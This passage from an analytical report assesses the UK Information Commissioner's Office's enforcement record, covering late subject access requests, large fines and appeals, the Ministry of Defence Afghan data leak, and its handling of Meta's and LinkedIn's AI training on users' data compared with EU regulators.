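Subject access requests are a more direct test, because an organisation either answers on time or does not. Besides the backlogs in Plymouth, Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues report that Norfolk County Council had answered more than half of its requests late since April 2021 and that the London Borough of Lewisham had answered 35% late. At Dorset Police, 24% of backlogged requests were more than a year old. The Home Office had handled more than 22,000 requests late by the time the ICO reprimanded it in 2022. These cases show that years of informal pressure can fail. The improvement among Scottish councils may show that such pressure can also succeed, but the ICO does not say how many met the 90% standard before it stepped in.

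Edwards's best evidence comes from the private sector. After warning leading websites about their cookie banners in 2023, the ICO extended its checks to the top 1,000, and 99% of them passed by May 2026. Here the ICO measured what organisations did, and most of them changed without a fine. But it had threatened enforcement from the start, and it sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 websites that still failed. The case supports warnings backed by a credible threat rather than reliance on goodwill.

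No comparable measurement exists for most of the law. Replying to a freedom of information request made in November 2024, the ICO said it did not monitor compliance levels across sectors and instead responded to complaints, breach reports and other intelligence. It therefore had no baseline for judging the public sector approach.

The ICO also lacked a good study showing that fines fail to deter public bodies when it adopted the policy in 2022. The material it later cited gave reasons for trying another approach. When its economists reviewed the literature two years later, they found that fines are an effective deterrent, though with limitations, and that motives in the public sector differ from those in business. The review partly undercuts Edwards's claim that evidence for fines is lacking, although he was talking about fines used on their own.

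### Whether large fines survive a challenge

The ICO's two best-known setbacks do not quite bear out Edwards's warning that big fines lead to long court battles.

British Airways paid £20 million in 2020, after the ICO first proposed a fine of well over £100 million. The ICO reduced the fine for mitigating factors and took off another £4 million because of the pandemic's effect on the airline's finances. It made these reductions after the airline contested its reasoning, without a tribunal ordering it to. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues complain that the ICO never properly explained why its original figure was so much higher. The case shows why a regulator shouldn't announce a figure too early, though the ICO still collected £20 million.

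The Experian case was a defeat for the ICO, but it concerned an enforcement notice rather than a fine. The first tribunal found in February 2023 that the ICO had "fundamentally misunderstood the actual outcomes" of the company's use of data. The ICO had also failed to assess the economic impact of its order. Better preparation might have avoided both problems. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the ICO's appeal but put some of the blame on the first tribunal, whose decision had been slow and poorly reasoned.

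More recent cases have gone better for the ICO. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour over a fine on DSG Retail, in a dispute about companies' legal duty to keep personal data secure. Capita admitted liability and agreed to pay a £14 million fine without appealing, and Advanced also settled. Such settlements avoid years of litigation, though the ICO may have to accept a smaller fine to get them.

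Without a settlement, Edwards's warning looks more accurate. The legal news service MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that £18.3 million of the year's £33.8 million in fines was still under appeal in July 2026. Capita did not appeal, so the disputed sum must include Reddit's fine, and it makes up more than nine-tenths of the fines the ICO imposed that year on anyone other than Capita. TikTok's case, by then more than three years old, suggests how long the appeals could take.

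Even so, the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) records that the office recovered £18.7 million in fines during 2025–26. The risk of litigation is therefore a reason to prepare cases well and settle some of them, rather than give up on large fines.

### The Afghan data leak

The Ministry of Defence had two serious data breaches involving Afghans who wanted to come to the UK after the Taliban took power. The first, an email breach in 2021, exposed the identities of 245 people. In December 2023 the ICO fined the ministry £350,000. It had started from £1 million and reduced the fine because of the difficult circumstances of the evacuation and its own public sector policy.

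The second was far larger. In February 2022 someone at the ministry sent out a spreadsheet with 33,000 lines of data connected to almost 19,000 applicants. Some entries also named relatives, and Erdos puts the number of people at risk of grave harm at up to 100,000. He adds that the leak "may even have resulted in some deaths".

The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023 and told the ICO within the 72 hours the law allows. The government then obtained a superinjunction, a court order that banned reporting of both the leak and the order itself. When the court lifted it in July 2025, the ICO said it had no plans to issue a fine, an enforcement notice or a reprimand. It had not opened a formal investigation either.

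Onwurah asked Edwards whether this was how the ICO normally handled a breach. He answered "No" in a reply published as ICO's *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025), citing the superinjunction and the classified material. Very few of his staff had the necessary security clearance, and the ministry would brief them only orally. So the ICO followed the ministry's investigation, asked about the causes of the leak and the ministry's response, and satisfied itself that the internal review was rigorous enough. Edwards wrote that this was, in substance, consistent with how the ICO had treated "a great many similar breach notifications".

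He gave the committee much the same explanation in person that October. The ICO has since reviewed which of its staff need higher clearance. The review was sensible, and it also suggests the shortage was avoidable.

These reasons explain why an investigation was difficult in 2023, but they are less convincing for the period after July 2025. The superinjunction had stopped the ICO from discussing the case publicly. Once it ended, the ICO could at least have published a reprimand, which carries no fine. Edwards told Onwurah only that he might reconsider if new information emerged.

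The comparison with "similar" breaches does not help Edwards much either. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO closed 91% of breach reports in 2025–26 with informal action, and most of those breaches presumably put nobody's life in danger. When Edwards fined the ministry for the email breach in December 2023, about four months after his office learned of the spreadsheet, he said it was necessary "to apply the full sanctions of the law" to breaches that put lives at risk.

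Open Rights Group and its co-signatories also called the ICO's failure to record how it reached its decision "extraordinary". This may be the most damaging detail of the case. The ICO had taken its information orally from the organisation it was supposed to regulate, so a written record of its reasoning was the main way for Parliament or the victims to check its judgement. The lack of a record also left the ICO without the published figure that Edwards had promised in 2022 for cases where it considered a fine and decided against one.

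The leak is much weaker evidence that the public sector approach failed to deter breaches. It happened about four months before Edwards announced the policy, when the ministry could still expect a full fine for a serious breach. The fine for the email breach also came after the leak, so it could not have prevented it.

Edwards tried instead to change the government's practices. On 25 July 2025 he wrote to Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister, urging the government to carry out in full the recommendations of a security review that followed the Northern Ireland police breach. His letter referred to a memorandum of understanding with the government, but the ICO later had to correct this because ministers had agreed only to set up a group of senior officials. The ICO and the government signed a memorandum in January 2026. It commits the government to a dedicated data protection team, training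 for all civil servants and a published annual statement on standards.

Onwurah's committee pursued the matter through letters and the October hearing. In November, ORG and its co-signatories requested an inquiry, which would go further.

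## AI training on personal data: the charge of permissiveness and the reply

The Open Rights Group accuses the ICO of letting AI developers use people's data as they like. Its petition says the office "ignored thousands of complaints from the public" and allowed Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to go ahead with using its users' data. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues had made a broader complaint in 2024, writing that the ICO had responded to AI mostly with guidance, research and debate, and that only three of the 73 paragraphs in its AI strategy concerned regulatory action.

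Some critics want the ICO to temporarily ban high-risk technologies until developers prove they comply with the law. The bans could cover the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models if they were "demonstrably trained on UK citizen data". They also want Parliament to require the developers of these models to tell the ICO where their training data came from.

The disclosure proposal is fairly modest. The regulator can already demand such information from one company at a time, and the new law would make disclosure routine. A ban would go much further. Almost any model trained on a large part of the web must contain data about people in the UK, so a strict regulator could shut down nearly every leading AI service in the country. Shutting them down would not remove anyone's data from existing models. A halt before training begins makes more sense, and Meta's UK users had one for three months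 in 2024.

### Meta and LinkedIn

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train generative AI on material people had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The plan covered posts, images, captions, comments and Stories by users over 18, but not private messages, according to the BBC's *Plans to use Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI criticised*. Meta relied on legitimate interests rather than consent, so users who disliked the plan had to object. The European campaign group noyb complained to 11 data protection authorities.

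Meta paused the plan on 14 June. The ICO (2024) said that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review plans". Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had also raised concerns, so the ICO was only partly responsible for the pause.

Because no order prevented Meta from starting again, Open Rights Group (2024) went ahead with a complaint in July on behalf of five users, including delli Santi. It asked the ICO to investigate fully, issue an urgent binding order, and prohibit the training unless users opted in.

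On 13 September Meta announced that it would resume AI training on personal data. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, said in a statement (ICO, 2024) that Meta had made it simpler for users to object and had given them longer to do so. He added that the ICO "has not provided regulatory approval for the processing" and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its own compliance.

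In *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024), Meta welcomed "the ICO's guidance supporting Meta's implementation" of legitimate interests and credited the regulator with providing "clarity and certainty". It promised to notify adult users inside its apps and to honour objections it had already received. Anyone reading only Meta's statement could reasonably conclude that the ICO had endorsed its AI training plan. The ICO could have settled the question by publishing its own view of whether the training was lawful.

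Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* called a simpler opt-out "an inadequate response". It also said Meta had expanded the plan to include comments, which seems to be a mistake, since the BBC had listed comments in the original plan.

ORG's claim that the ICO "ignored" complaints is also a little too strong, at least for ORG's own complaint. O'Callaghan, the ICO's head of public affairs, replied to it on 25 September, twelve days after Meta's announcement (*ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*, 2024). He wrote that the office had "taken note" of the complaint and was "confident in our ongoing regulatory approach", and offered a meeting. But he did not address ORG's legal arguments or promise an investigation. According to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, the ICO later closed the complaint "summarily", along with other people's.

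Outsiders cannot check how hard the ICO pressed Meta. When someone asked for its correspondence and minutes, the ICO (2024) refused, arguing that companies would be less willing to work with it if they feared disclosure. That is a real risk for a regulator that depends on cooperation, but the refusal leaves the public with only two short statements from which to judge three months of talks.

Delli Santi (2024), in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, suggests that the ICO took no action to avoid appeals from companies with vast resources, and withheld approval to avoid committing itself to an interpretation of legitimate interests that might conflict with EU law. He has no direct evidence of this motive, but he is right that the effect was to leave the law on training unclear.

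The ICO handled LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, in much the same way. LinkedIn had started training AI on its UK users' data, but suspended this in September 2024 after the ICO raised concerns. Delli Santi correctly predicted that the suspension would be temporary. A year later, the ICO updated *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024) to say that LinkedIn would now resume training, and that the office was pleased the company had improved its explanations, simplified its opt-out and given users longer to object.

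However, delli Santi had also cited LinkedIn as evidence that companies regarded UK data as "fair game" compared with EU data. That became harder to argue when LinkedIn resumed training AI on UK users' data, because it extended training to the European Economic Area at the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025).

### Applying the legitimate interests test

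In its statements about Meta, the ICO does not work through the three parts of the legitimate interests test. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne did so in May 2025, when a German consumer organisation sought an injunction against Meta's AI training. The ruling is not binding in the UK, but the court applied the EU law from which the UK test comes.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate economic interest in developing and selling an AI assistant. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, it also said that a company must describe its interest clearly and precisely. ORG's complaint had argued that Meta failed to do this. ORG said the wording in Meta's privacy policy, developing "artificial intelligence technology", described a means and not a purpose, because it would equally cover a chat assistant, a credit-ranking system or a military drone.

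ORG was right about the wording of the policy. Its argument that making money is not a legitimate interest is weaker, because the law allows commercial interests. Meta's September 2024 statement was more specific and referred to generative AI for its own features. But Pesch (2025), a German law professor, points out in *AI hot mess* that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model with no fixed set of uses, and that the Cologne judgment never mentions Llama. A court cannot easily assess a model's risks without knowing what people will use it for.

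On necessity, Meta persuaded the court that it had considered alternatives, such as computer-generated ("synthetic") data, and that they would not work as well. In the UK, Meta said it wanted its models to reflect "British culture, history and idiom". This is a good reason to use some British posts, but not obviously a reason to use every adult's public posts, regardless of when they were written. ORG had complained that the plan had no time limit.

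LinkedIn's later talks with the Irish regulator suggest the ICO could have pressed Meta harder here. The DPC (2025) reported that LinkedIn had reduced the types of data it would use and the period they would come from. At least one large company could therefore train its models on less data than it had first proposed.

When balancing Meta's interests against people's rights, the Cologne court gave weight to the fact that Meta used only public material, removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and let users object before training began. It also found that users could expect AI training on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, because Meta had told them about it by then. Someone who posted a family photograph in 2012 could not have expected this, so the case for Meta's use of older material depends heavily on users' ability to opt out.

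An opt-out protects people who feel strongly, if they know about it and act in time. According to ORG's complaint, Meta's first notice made this difficult because the email's subject line mentioned neither AI nor the right to object, and the objection form asked for irrelevant personal details. In-app notices and a simpler form should have fixed much of this for active users, but the notices would not reach someone who stopped using Facebook years ago and left their posts public.

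People without accounts are in a worse position because, according to Pesch, Meta had no process for anyone to object to the use of information that others had posted about them. This also affects users who have objected, because their names and faces may still appear in friends' public posts. Pesch adds that children who lied about their age to open adult accounts lose the protection Meta gives to under-18s.

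Some of this information, such as details of a person's health, is sensitive and has extra legal protection. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court thought the ban on using other people's sensitive data applied only once the person concerned asked for its removal, though the judges were not entirely sure. Few people will ask for this if they have never seen the post containing their data. Pesch argues that legitimate interests cannot justify using sensitive data at all.

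The timing of an objection also matters, because a developer cannot readily remove one person's data from a trained model. A late objection can stop future training but cannot undo training already done. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, advised LinkedIn users in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to object before training started on 3 November 2025, since the system could not "unlearn" their data afterwards. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that this inability to remove data might conflict with the right to have data erased.

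How much this harms people is uncertain. The Cologne court thought it would not be very serious if a model repeated posts anyone could already read. Pesch replies that researchers have extracted personal contact details from several models, and that a model may invent false claims about the people in its training data.

Delli Santi argues for consent on practical grounds. He says that nobody can keep track of every online service that reuses their data, and that people would willingly agree if the products served their needs. The first point is more convincing than the second, because many people ignore requests of every kind, although this also means that Meta cannot treat a failure to object as approval. He also claims that letting platforms skip consent gives them an unfair advantage over smaller rivals. It might, but a strict consent rule could help the platforms even more, since Meta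 can ask its users directly and a start-up that copies data from the web cannot.

The balance could reasonably favour Meta in the case of adults it clearly informed. Using data about people who had no realistic chance to object is much harder to justify. The changes the ICO announced helped the adults Meta had informed but did almost nothing for people who could not realistically object.

### What the ICO asked of developers

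Edwards said in May 2024 that he wanted the ICO to move away from being "the regulator of no", as Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues report. "We want to say, how to, not don't do," he said. In a speech to the technology industry in December 2023, he had also warned that companies would not profit from misusing people's data to gain an advantage with AI.

The ICO set out its view of the law in a consultation on generative AI that ran through 2024. In its response that December, it said legitimate interests remained the only lawful basis likely to be available for training on data copied from the web. But it did not accept that such copying was always necessary, so developers had to show why they could not use other sources, such as data that publishers had collected openly and licensed to them. It also said developers would struggle to pass the balancing part of the legitimate interests test if people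 did not know how their data was being used.

These demands are stricter than ORG's account of the ICO might suggest, but the question is whether anyone enforced them. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues argue that when a regulator finds enforcement hard, its guidance can diverge from what it is prepared to act on, as they say happened with adtech.

In June 2025 the ICO published a strategy on AI and biometrics (the use of physical features such as faces to identify people). The ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It also said it would seek assurances from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI services, about how they used personal data in training.

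A freedom of information response from the ICO shows that it wrote to OpenAI and Google in June 2023 to ask about their use of personal data for generative AI. Another response (ICO, 2024) shows that it wrote to Microsoft and met X and LinkedIn before asking them for information.

*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, October 2026) reported that ten leading AI firms had committed to improve their data protection after an ICO call for evidence. *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) reported that the developers had "made, or committed to make" changes.

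This is probably the best evidence that engagement can influence AI developers, because it reached ten companies, whereas a single fine would have reached one. But it came more than three years after the first letters, and some of the changes had been promised but not yet made. In that time, the industry trained several generations of models on data it may not be able to remove.

### Action on other uses of AI

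Most of the ICO's formal action on AI concerned how organisations used it rather than how developers trained it. In February 2024, the ICO ordered Serco to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centres. It also reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School for using facial recognition to take canteen payments.

The ICO was gentler with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice over the My AI chatbot because it thought Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a final order. The threat of an order apparently worked, although Snap had already released the chatbot to millions of people.

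The ICO's audits of AI recruitment tools relied on cooperation alone. In November 2024 it reported that some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The Open Rights Group complains that no enforcement followed. The criticism is fair if the practices were unlawful, because improving a tool does not help the applicants it has already rejected.

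The case of Clearview AI, an American company, is closer to the dispute about training. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition service for police forces and other agencies. In 2022 the ICO fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned both decisions the following year because Clearview served foreign law enforcement and security bodies. The tribunal held that UK data protection law did not cover those bodies' activities. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues call this "a self-inflicted defeat", because the ICO had not disputed that the law excluded the acts of foreign governments.

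Their assessment now looks too harsh. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that UK data protection law did apply to Clearview, and sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide the rest of the company's appeal. The ruling strengthens the regulator's position against foreign companies that copy British people's data from the web, which could include AI developers. But more than three years after the fine, no tribunal had decided whether Clearview broke the law.

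The most serious recent case concerns Grok, the chatbot that X offers its users. According to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), the ICO contacted X and xAI, Grok's developer, on 7 January 2026 about reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. The ICO (2026) announced formal investigations of both companies on 3 February. The ICO acted quickly, but its investigations concerned the images Grok produced and the safeguards in its design, not whether X could lawfully train Grok on users' posts. Neither the ICO nor the Information Commission appears to have announced an outcome.

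### How EU regulators and courts treated AI training

When ORG criticised the ICO in the autumn of 2024, Meta had resumed its plans in the UK, but they were still on hold across the EU. The DPC had asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a formal opinion on AI training. The board published general criteria that December. Meta then revised its plans and began training on EU users' data on 27 May 2025, more than eight months after announcing that it would resume in the UK.

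Much as in the UK, Meta could use EU users' public posts unless they objected. But the DPC (2025) had obtained, or at least disclosed, more safeguards than the ICO. It listed filters on the training data and the model's output, updated risk assessments, and controls that let users make all their old posts private. It also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked.

The DPC was as reluctant as the ICO to say that such training was lawful, and its position on LinkedIn was similar to Almond's. It wrote in November 2025 that it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of personal data, but that LinkedIn's changes had made further intervention unnecessary for the time being.

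German courts did not stop Meta either. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the Cologne ruling convincing, notes that the court's reasoning was in line with European regulators' assessments. Hamburg's data protection authority had told the court it would start urgent proceedings against Meta, but dropped the idea after the ruling. In August another German court rejected a Dutch foundation's application because the foundation had waited too long. An Amsterdam court did rule against Meta in June 2025, but only for one user. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* records that the court barred Meta from using his data until the main case was decided, largely because the use would be irreversible.

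The similar results may mean that the ICO was reasonable or, as Pesch argues, that European authorities were lenient too. She complains that the Cologne judges relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page DPC press release, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no legal provision. She says the judges also reversed the views they had expressed at the hearing. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the losing side. The ruling was a quick decision on an injunction, so it did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

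The ICO looks more lenient in the case of X, which had quietly started training its AI on users' posts. The DPC took the company to court, and X signed an undertaking to suspend its use of EU users' data. The ICO met X and requested information, but UK users got no comparable undertaking at the time.

Italy's regulator went furthest, banning ChatGPT in March 2023. But OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after giving users clearer information and a way to opt out of having their data used for training.
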